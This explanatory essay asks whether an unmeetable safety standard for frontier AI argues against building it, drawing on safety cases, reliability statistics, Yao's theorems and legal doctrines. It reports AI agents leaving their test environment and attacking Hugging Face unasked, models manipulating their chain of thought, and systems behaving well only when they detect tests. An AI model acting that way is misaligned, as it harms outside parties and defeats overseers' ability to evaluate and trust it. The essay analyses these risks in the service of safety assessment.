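# Whether an unreachable AI safety standard argues for not building the system

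## The standard, the shortfall and the two conclusions drawn from it

A safety standard for an AI system is the level of demonstrated safety that the system must reach before anyone may build or use it. Some critics of AI development hold that a system able to cause irreversible catastrophe must meet a very demanding standard, and that no developer can currently meet it. Some people conclude from this shortfall that nobody should build the system. Others conclude that the standard is bad because nobody can meet it, and that developers and regulators should replace it with one that a careful company could satisfy.

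The dispute mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems that qualify change as the technology advances, so legislators have had to write their own definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, takes its scope from a Californian statute on frontier models and from the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

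### Alignment, assurance and safety cases

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, divides the problem into goal alignment and value alignment in *An Alien Mind*. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to accomplish the task in front of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles and applies them sensibly when its instructions conflict or when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training. He regards value alignment as the long-term problem, and it is difficult because a model has to generalise from the situations it was trained on to different ones.

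One failure occurred in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. According to Pachocki, the agents respected one boundary, against manipulating people, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety. A safe system would fail a standard of demonstrated safety if nobody could show that it was safe, so failing the standard does not prove that a system is dangerous. But anyone who builds the system anyway is relying on something other than evidence that it is safe.

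The usual way to present assurance is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which have a history in safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" means that some risk remains and someone must decide how much is tolerable. "In a given context" means that a case for a model answering questions does not carry over to the same model with internet access. AI companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, which link capability levels to required safeguards. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

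The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate forum that developers should demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he admits that "safe" is still too ill-defined to serve as a requirement. As a minimum, he would require proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, though he adds that passing these tests would not make it harmless. His rule applies at release. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability, which is a reason to apply a standard before training begins.

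### The security mindset

The most demanding version of the standard comes from computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation, explained it in two fictional dialogues between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. In the first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Random testing at a billion inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program might. The designer should therefore assume that someone will find and exploit any flaw. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines attacks and blocks them, for example by hiding the password file, encrypting it and hiding the key. Someone with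 the security mindset looks for the assumption these defences depend on and removes the need for it. The computer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that cannot serve as the password, so a thief who reads the file still cannot log in. Coral thinks a system's security rests on "a story about why that system is safe", with as few assumptions as possible and one main defence that ought to hold by itself. A list of patched failures cannot replace that story because it covers only the failures somebody thought of.

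Yudkowsky applies this to AI because he thinks the trouble comes from optimisation, not malice. Any process that searches hard for a particular result can push a system into rare states that its designers never imagined. He recalls proposing a way to measure how quickly an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight. His listener thought such speed unlikely, but Yudkowsky answered that the design should be safe at any speed, for example by suspending the system after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it.

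The analogy is weaker in one respect, because password hashing is a known solution and nobody has yet offered a comparable one for the values of a trained neural network. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment and security controls as three safeguards that reinforce each other. Coral doesn't object to backup defences, but she would want to know which of these could hold if the others failed.

### Back down, or do not build

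Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, presents the dispute through a dialogue about a start-up. Amber has invested in the company, whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Coral says that a secure version would need a founder or cofounder with a rare skill, a narrower product, and at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. When she learns that the company has no way to limit its losses from a failure, she agrees that the world would be better off without it. Amber protests that the requirement is unreasonably difficult and asks her to back down a little. Coral had already answered this in the first dialogue: "You think you're negotiating with me, but you're really negotiating with Murphy's Law."

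Amber has a better case than the dialogue gives her. A standard that every possible project fails cannot help an investor choose between a careful project and a careless one. Partial improvement also seems worth having, and Amber says that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice that improves them fivefold leaves them at 200,000 to 1, so the chance of success is still practically zero. The same fivefold improvement would take a project from a 15% chance of success to about 47%. The value of partial improvement therefore depends on where the project starts. Coral's starting figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real AI developer.

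A reader commenting on the sequel raised the more practical objection that banks and shops lose a tolerable sum to fraud every year and spend far less on prevention than security experts would like, and that perhaps they are right to. Coral concedes much of this. For software that destroys nothing important when it fails, she thinks fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of resources. Both sides therefore accept a lower standard where losses are small and recoverable. The conclusion that nobody should build the system depends on the further claim that the losses from an AI failure would be large and irrecoverable.

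Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to build it. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's point seems correct but incomplete. If care can reduce the risk, someone still has to say how far it must fall before building is acceptable, and show that it has fallen that far.

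### Four senses of "unreachable"

The claim that no one can meet the standard may mean that meeting it is impossible in principle, that present methods are inadequate, that there is too little time, or that a single developer cannot meet it while competing with others. These problems call for different remedies.

**Impossible in principle.** On this view, no method could ever secure lasting control over machines more capable than their makers. Russell attributes the view to Alan Turing, quoting a 1951 lecture in which Turing expected the machines "to take control" at some stage. Turing hedged this forecast with "it seems probable" and did not offer a proof. If someone did prove it, neither money nor time would help, and the remedy would be never to build that class of system. A standard also becomes impossible to meet if it demands certainty. Russell's own summary mentions the inability to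 ensure safety "with absolute certainty", but even Coral does not claim certainty for hashed passwords. Where the demand for certainty is the only obstacle, the sensible response is to restate the standard without it.

**Beyond present methods.** Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers must therefore rely on checking what models do. OpenAI has mainly bet on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. The remedy is research, and Russell expects that a legal duty to prove safety would push developers into doing it. But Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment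 and monitoring has generally been intertwined with progress in AI itself, so stopping all development might also delay the work needed to meet the standard.

**Beyond the time available.** Researchers may know what work to do and still not finish it before more dangerous systems arrive. Amodei makes this argument in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This supports delay if researchers can use the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little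 sense, because the models of that period were too weak to reveal much about deception or autonomous action. He is not a neutral judge of whether his own industry should have paused, but any delay raises the question of how researchers would use the time.

**Beyond a single developer under competition.** An industry may be able to meet a standard that would ruin any one company trying to meet it alone. Coral argues that if everyone has the same tools, a rival can always take a fast, careful method, remove the care and go faster. Even short delays matter in this race. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The remedy is coordination. OpenAI's global affairs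 chief, Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone. Competition makes stopping expensive but does not prevent it, and a company that blames its shortfall on rivals has a commercial interest in rules that would bind them too.

More than one of these problems can exist at once, so Pachocki is consistent when he describes a gap in present methods and also calls for international coordination. Coordination can give researchers more time, but it cannot supply the missing theory.

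### Halt, pause, pacing and capability cap

A halt stops a defined class of AI development, either for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition. A conditional halt needs a resumption condition, which states what developers must show, and to whom, before they restart. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary, often one that a company imposes on particular training runs. OpenAI's measures of August 2026 included a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold until there was more evidence of alignment. Pauses are often partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay.

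Pacing means slowing capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take adequate time over alignment and safeguards, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but how much time is adequate remains vague. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, drawing on The Verge, calls pacing a deliberately fuzzy word for targeted slowdowns. OpenAI, however, has used the word for a package that included a pause.

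A capability cap limits how capable a system may become, based on what developers can currently assure, but not how fast it gets there. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a cap for superintelligent systems, with safeguards required before each successive threshold. Amodei's proposals for legislation come close to this. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than limit computing power, though he still considers a halt neither viable nor desirable. A cap or a conditional halt can enforce the standard, because development stops when developers can no longer provide the required assurance. Pacing alone does not enforce it, since a company can build slowly and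 still build a system that fails.

The question became practical in 2026 because developers began to report the shortfall themselves. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that by the end of November Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, because it had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had.

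## How the stakes set the bar, and why it may be out of reach

One way to set the bar for a catastrophic risk is to decide how much expected loss is tolerable and divide it by the harm an accident would do. Expected loss is the probability of the accident multiplied by that harm. Suppose a society would tolerate ten expected deaths a year from an AI system, and the accident it fears would kill all 8 billion people alive. The tolerable probability is then ten divided by 8 billion, or 1.25 in a billion a year. If the society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths a year, the tolerable probability rises to 1.25 in ten million. Accepting a 1% chance each year would mean tolerating 80 million expected deaths a year.

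Physicists have had a version of this argument about particle colliders. Some people feared that two experiments might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could destroy the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical data to argue that the chance of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calculated that this bound still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000, although that group also thought physical theory ruled the catastrophe out. Kent argued that people should agree on acceptable risk bounds well before any risky experiment, in debates that include experts with no stake in the experiment.

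The division treats one accident that kills 8 billion people as equal to 800 million accidents that kill ten people each. Risk analysts can be stricter about large accidents by using an F-N curve, which sets a tolerable frequency F for an accident that kills N people. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives the usual form as F × Nᵃ ≤ k, where k is a constant and a is at least 1. If a is 1, this is the same division. If a is 2, and the society tolerates one accident a year that kills ten people, the tolerable frequency for 8 billion deaths falls to about 1.6 in a billion billion a year. The choice of exponent matters far more than the choice between 10 and 1,000 tolerable deaths. Neither version counts the benefits of AI, which might justify a looser bar, or the people who would never be born, which might justify a stricter one.

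A rule like this seems to let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends the principle that larger disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, replies that the objection does not apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Elon Musk's estimate of the chance of doom at 10% to 20% and Dario Amodei's at 10% to 25%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts that such estimates do not come from statistical trials, but points out that risk managers often have to use rough expert judgements when they cannot avoid a decision. I think the reply is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer one very low bar to another.

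### The bars that people have named

In September 2026 Sam Altman said it was "unacceptable to be taking like a 10% chance of killing everybody" before the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). He wanted nobody to take a risk "anywhere close to that". CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026) adds that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, and that his point was the same "Whether it's 10 or eight or six". Altman therefore rejected even a 6% risk, which amounts to 480 million expected deaths, but did not name a risk he would accept. Shontell reports him as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. Taken literally, that sets the bar at zero risk, and no evidence could show that a powerful system had met it. But Altman also said he believed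 companies could avoid the risks he was rejecting, so he did not think the bar he was describing was unreachable.

Yudkowsky set a much looser standard in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He wanted an AGI that could perform one "pivotal" task, large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that would kill everybody. He would accept one that could do this with a "less than fifty percent [chance] of killing more than one billion people". He says he is not asking for provable alignment or absolute certainty. He sets the bar this low because he expects less careful developers to build a deadly system within months or a few years if a careful one abstains.

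Yao's bar is one failure in a billion, and civil aviation uses a similar figure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that catastrophic failures on a civil transport aircraft occur less than once in a billion hours. They consider this reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

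How strict a risk limit is depends on its unit as well as its number. The worked example's limit of 1.25 in a billion per year is about 7,000 times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Yao's limit is one in a billion per operation, and he calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would then fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days. To meet the yearly limit, the same system could fail in only about 4 of every 10²⁰ decisions. Yao says that society will demand one in a billion for high-impact systems, but his section on deriving the figure only repeats this claim.

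Yudkowsky and Yao both think that developers cannot meet the bar, but they mean different bars. Yudkowsky says that present techniques are not on course to achieve even a significant chance of survivors in the time available. He does not think the problem is impossible in principle, and writes that people with a textbook from 100 years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thinks that a developer who got the risk below near-certain extinction could probably get it down to 5% with slightly more effort. Yao claims that a one-in-a-billion risk is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system. The complaint that critics demand near-perfection could therefore answer Yao, but not Yudkowsky.

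### How much testing each bar requires

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, an evaluator needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%. For small p, that takes about 3/p trials, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A bar of 1.25 in a billion a year therefore requires about 2.4 billion trial-years without a failure. The table applies the exact formula to the bars above.

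| Bar | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 50% per use (Yudkowsky) | 5 uses |
| Below 6% by the end of the decade (the lowest figure Altman rejected) | 49 reruns of the period |
| One in a billion per decision (Yao) | 3 billion decisions, or 35 days at 1,000 a second |
| One in a billion per hour (aviation) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| 1.25 in a billion per year (worked example) | 2.4 billion years |

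Five trials is a small number, but each would require giving a system the power to kill a billion people and waiting to see whether it did. Yudkowsky calls the first such trial the "first critical try". Researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but he expects some problems to appear only once a system is dangerous. Meeting his bar therefore requires extrapolating from weak systems to dangerous ones, and running more tests on weak systems does not remove that difficulty.

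The strict bars require a prohibitive amount of testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

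Fixing faults along the way does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure records of six real programs to estimate how long it would take to reach the same standard. For one program, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

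AI developers have the advantage of being able to test many copies of a model at once. A million copies would reduce 2.4 billion years to 2,400, and a billion would reduce it to 2.4. But identical copies share every flaw, so if a flaw appears only after some event in the world, testing a million copies before that event won't reveal it.

Simulation has similar limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that evaluators must then worry more about whether they can trust the test environment and the program that judges the results. The Israeli news site ynet reports that OpenAI's agents left their test environment before attacking Hugging Face, which gives a practical reason for this worry.

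Engineers trust some systems that they could never test for long enough, because they have other grounds for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how strong those grounds must be. An observer who starts with no information and sees a system run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will run for at least as long again, so expecting a median of a billion hours before failure requires a billion hours without failure. Anyone who wants a median of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must practically believe in the million hours before testing starts. For a bridge, that belief can come from a well-understood theory and a generous margin of strength. Software usually has no equivalent of that margin, because a small change in input can produce a completely different output.

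A good track record justifies only limited confidence in the next attempt. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. On this reasoning, ten generations of AI models without a catastrophe would be very little evidence that the next one meets a one-in-a-billion bar. The formula also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the next model is built to do things that its predecessors could not.

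### When the system can recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the system behaves in tests as it will in use. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from test data requires this, and with ordinary software it is mostly a matter of choosing realistic inputs. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well for that reason. If it does, the rule of three bounds its failure rate in tests but not in use, which is the rate the evaluator wants to know.

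Suppose evaluators run 3 million tests and see no failures, which would normally support a failure rate below one in a million. If the system recognises 99.9% of these as tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 tests were informative, and they support a failure rate below one in a thousand. The evaluators would not know how many tests the system had recognised, so they could not correct for this. If it recognised all of them, the tests would put no limit on the failure rate.

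The test results are not independent either, because a single disposition in the system can decide all of them. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a system will pass every test it detects. A trustworthy system would pass the same tests, so even a million passes would give the evaluator no reason to change the 10% estimate. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky described this kind of deception as a problem that would emerge in sufficiently capable systems. He guessed, with little to go on, that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence might first appear after that, when a system could already be hiding the evidence.

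Several layers of protection can help, but multiplying their failure rates is usually a mistake. Three safeguards that each failed once in a thousand times would all fail together once in a billion times if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli think that engineers cannot justify assuming independence even for separately written versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini's reason is that an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard input, so it is more likely than average to make the others fail. The same concern applies when one AI model monitors another, since a situation strange enough to make the monitored model fail may make the monitor fail too.

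### Arguments in place of tests

If testing cannot support a very low probability, a developer might try to argue for one from an understanding of the system. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert who calculates a tiny risk is giving the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made an arithmetical mistake.

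Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the safety case. Refining the one-in-a-billion estimate would barely change the total risk. To reduce it substantially, the developer would have to lower the chance of a flaw or make sure that a flaw would not lead to catastrophe.

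Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini note that proofs can contain errors, but think better techniques could greatly reduce this problem. They worry more that the real system and its surroundings may differ from the formal description to which the proof applies. Proving that an AI system will never cause a catastrophe would require a formal description of a catastrophe and of everything in the world that might contribute to one.

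### What Yao's theorems prove

Yao goes beyond claiming that evidence is hard to get. In his abstract, he promises five independent mathematical proofs of fundamental barriers to safe and highly capable AI. Later in the paper he writes that this is "not a declaration of impossibility", a more modest statement that is closer to what he shows.

His best result argues that deciding whether an arbitrary policy, meaning a rule that gives an output for every input, is safe on all inputs is coNP-complete. For problems of this type, anyone can check a counterexample quickly, but no known method always confirms quickly that none exists. His proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true whatever values its variables take. A fast way to verify every policy would therefore also verify every such formula quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method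 exists.

This limit applies to any method that must work for every policy, including policies built to be hard to check. A developer needs to verify only one system and has some choice over its design. Similarly, no program can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that counts to ten and quits clearly will. Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if the design lends itself to it. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that claiming the same limits for all systems "would be absurd", because safety software ranges from a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system to the huge networks of air traffic control. This is little help in verifying large neural networks today, since developers train them for performance and don't design them to be checkable, but it does mean that the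 obstacle comes from present methods rather than from a limit in principle.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice. He answers that a capable and misaligned system would look for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This argument resembles the security mindset and is a good reason to worry about worst cases, but it does not turn a theorem about all policies into a theorem about the one a developer has built.

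He also says the result still holds if we tolerate some error, as long as the tolerance is smaller than the smallest error rate an imperfect policy could have. If inputs are equally likely 100-bit strings, a single bad input gives an error rate of about 8 in 10³¹. The theorem covers only tolerances below that, and one in a billion is far above it. The threshold in Yao's formula gets smaller as systems become more complex, so a fixed bar of one in a billion eventually falls outside the range he calls intractable, although he claims the opposite.

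His geometric argument seems weaker. He says that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would almost never find them. His proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings being thin, but a region with a thin boundary can still have volume, just as a coastline has no area although the land behind it does. In his own simulation, about 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. A 1% hazard is far too high for a catastrophic risk, but the result is little evidence of zero volume. Training also does not choose settings at random.

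Yao's argument that the tolerable error must approach zero as capability grows has a different gap, because it assumes that the possible damage grows without limit. If the worst loss is 8 billion lives, the bar in the worked example never gets stricter than 1.25 in a billion a year, however capable the system becomes.

He is more convincing when he says that, for any finite set of tests, some policy would pass them all and still be catastrophically unsafe. A developer whose only evidence is a list of passed tests therefore has not ruled out that its model is such a policy, though this does not mean that it is one.

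### What developers can demonstrate now

According to ynet, Altman said in September 2026 that safety standards were not yet mature enough to push capabilities far beyond their current level. He also said that OpenAI had begun preparing safety cases before training runs that it expected to raise capabilities significantly. Strong enough evidence for these safety cases is hard to find. A theory of generalisation could justify more confidence than testing supports, but Pachocki says the field lacks one.

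A model's chain of thought might show that the model has recognised a test, which can make the test uninformative. Evaluators are losing this check as the chain of thought becomes less dependable.

There is also no accepted way to estimate the risk that remains. Altman's remark that he did not know how anyone could estimate a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable reply to a journalist, but it is awkward for a company that has to show that the risk is much lower. If no method can distinguish a 10% risk from a 6% risk, no method can demonstrate that a system is below either. The true risk could still be small, but no one would be able to show that it met even a bar millions of times looser than 1.25 in a billion a year.

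## What follows when a safety standard cannot be met

The argument against building has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody should build the system unless it meets the safety standard.
2. Nobody can make the system meet the standard.
3. Therefore, nobody should build the system.

People who agree about the shortfall can still reject the conclusion. Their argument is a reductio, which rejects a premise because it leads to an absurd conclusion:

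1. Nobody can make the system meet the safety standard.
2. Somebody may build the system, because forbidding it would be absurd.
3. Therefore, it is false that nobody should build the system unless it meets the standard.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that their conclusions must be true if their premises are. They share the premise that the system does not meet the standard. The argument against building adds the rule that somebody may build the system only if it meets the standard, and it follows that nobody may build it. The reductio instead adds the premise that somebody may build the system, and it follows that the rule is false, because the system is a counterexample to it.

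Three claims in this dispute cannot all be true: that a system should not be built unless it meets the safety standard, that the standard cannot be met, and that building the system is permissible. At least one has to be rejected, but logic alone does not determine which. Amodei keeps the first and third and rejects the second when he writes that it is possible to build AI safely.

The same constraint applies to degrees of confidence. At most two of the three claims are true, so a consistent person's probabilities for them cannot add up to more than 2. Someone who is 90% sure of the shortfall and 70% sure of the rule can be at most 40% sure that building is permissible.

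Both arguments also need the standard to stay the same throughout. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that solutions to the alignment problem can only ever be "probabilistic, not airtight". He thinks a superintelligent system would exploit any hole, so developers should pause. If the standard is an airtight solution, it is easy to believe that AI falls short, but the rule is hard to defend because hardly anything people build is airtight. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world" and that a solution is either good enough or not. The rule is much easier to accept if the standard is "good enough", but Hunt would then have to show that AI cannot meet this lower standard, not just that it cannot be perfect.

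The conclusion should also depend on whether the standard cannot be met yet or can never be met. If present methods are inadequate, that is a reason not to build with them, but not a reason never to build. Hunt suspects that real solutions may never come, yet he asks only for a pause while the world debates AI safety. If no solution exists, the debate could not produce one, though it could lead to a permanent ban.

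### Evidence for each claim

Evidence for the rule would include the size of the possible loss, the risks societies already tolerate from other hazards, and whether the people exposed have agreed to the risk. Evidence against it would be cases in which the same rule would clearly have led people to the wrong decision, and its critics offer several past technologies as examples. The fact that a company would have to stop is not evidence against the rule, because a rule about when to build is supposed to stop some projects.

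The claim that nobody can meet the standard is a technical one. Developers could test it by writing safety cases and giving them to independent reviewers, or by planting hidden faults in a model and seeing whether evaluators find them. One sound safety case for a sufficiently capable system would refute the claim. Repeated failures would make it more likely but wouldn't prove it, since a later attempt might succeed.

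Defenders of permission to build would also have to show what people would lose if nobody built the system, and why that loss is worse than the risk. A reductio against the rule works only if the supposedly absurd conclusion, that nobody should build the system, is less believable than the rule itself. If "absurd" just means that stopping would bring large losses, someone who accepts the rule has no reason to give it up, because they already knew it could.

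### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do something they cannot do. By this principle, if developers cannot build a safe system, they have no duty to build one, so it seems unfair to hold them to the standard.

The standard requires that any system a developer builds be safe, but it does not require the developer to build anything. A developer who cannot build a safe system can therefore still comply by not building one. This option remains open, though it may be very costly, to a company that has already spent billions of dollars on a project.

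The principle that "ought implies can" would matter more if someone also had a duty to build the system. A surgeon without sterile instruments should postpone a cosmetic operation, but may have to operate at once on a patient who is bleeding to death. In the emergency, the surgeon cannot fulfil both the duty to operate and the duty to operate safely. The possible benefits of AI give developers a reason to build it, but not a duty. To use the surgeon's excuse, a developer would have to show that not building the system would itself be disastrous.

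New York's highest court applied a conditional duty of this kind in *People v. Decina*, a 1956 case whose opinions appear in Open Casebook's *Actus Reus*. Emil Decina lost consciousness while driving in Buffalo, and his car killed four children. Prosecutors charged him with culpably negligent driving. He could not have steered safely while unconscious, but the court held that the charge described a crime because he knew he was subject to seizures and, by driving alone, "deliberately took a chance by making a conscious choice of a course of action". McCurn (1956), writing for a lower court in the same case, had already said that a driver could be guilty if he knew of a condition that would deprive him of control and could foresee that it was likely to occur. Both courts nevertheless held that Decina should have a new trial, because the main medical evidence came from a confidential conversation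 with a hospital doctor.

The risk on any one journey may have been small. According to the doctor, Decina had blacked out four or five times in 1954. If he had five blackouts a year at random times, the chance of one during a given half-hour drive would be about 1 in 3,500. The court did not make this calculation, but its reasoning did not require an accident to be likely on that trip. The court stressed that he knew about his condition and that an uncontrolled car is highly dangerous.

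Judge Desmond dissented, partly through a reductio that would "test by its consequences" the majority's reading of the law. Heart disease, diabetes, sneezing fits and even a locking knee can make a driver lose control, so he thought the ruling could make criminals of an unknown number of the state's 5 million licensed drivers. The majority also used a reductio, arguing that if Decina's unconsciousness excused him, a man could drink freely, hope no harm would follow and escape prosecution when he killed someone. Desmond answered that a drunk driver already knows he is drunk, whereas a seizure is only a future possibility.

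The majority in People v. Decina dealt with the hard cases by narrowing the rule. It distinguished Decina, who knew he was prone to seizures, from a driver who has a sudden heart attack with no warning. Someone defending the AI safety standard could similarly limit it to systems that could cause irreversible catastrophe. The standard would then not apply to many technologies that a broader rule might forbid.

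### When reasonable care is not enough

American courts have a separate doctrine for activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. They often follow the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. Section 520 of its second edition lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) quotes the full list, which includes the likelihood and severity of harm, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location and how valuable it is to the community. The factor closest to an unreachable safety standard is the "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care".

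An activity that qualifies for strict liability is usually still legal, but whoever carries it on must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. In *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp* (E.D. Va. 1991), a federal court quoted an earlier decision under which the law will tolerate such an activity, but the company must "pay its way by insuring the public against the injury it causes". The third edition of the Restatement keeps this approach. The version in Lewis & Clark Law School's course materials applies strict liability to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

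Sykes discusses a case in which a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, near Chicago in 1979. The clean-up cost just under $1 million. The trial court held the chemical company strictly liable, partly because care could not completely eliminate the risk of a spill. Judge Richard Posner reversed the decision on appeal. He thought the danger from a carefully maintained tank car was negligible, so ordinary liability for carelessness was enough. Hunt and Leike disagree about AI in the same way, over whether any remaining risk matters or only a substantial one.

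Posner explained that strict liability gives people a reason to move, change or reduce a dangerous activity, "perhaps to the vanishing point". A company that must pay for every accident may decide the activity isn't worth it, so the law can discourage the activity without banning it. Sykes thinks the outcome of the case was sensible but doubts that the Restatement's six factors are a good way to choose between strict liability and negligence.

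Strict liability counts against the claim that an activity must stop whenever nobody can make it safe. But its usual remedy depends on somebody being able to pay afterwards. In a New York case that Posner cites, the owner of a vegetable garden recovered his loss from a balloonist who crashed there. No company could compensate for a billion deaths, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim. Strict liability might therefore work for smaller AI accidents, but a government would need to act before the largest ones occurred.

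### One developer among many

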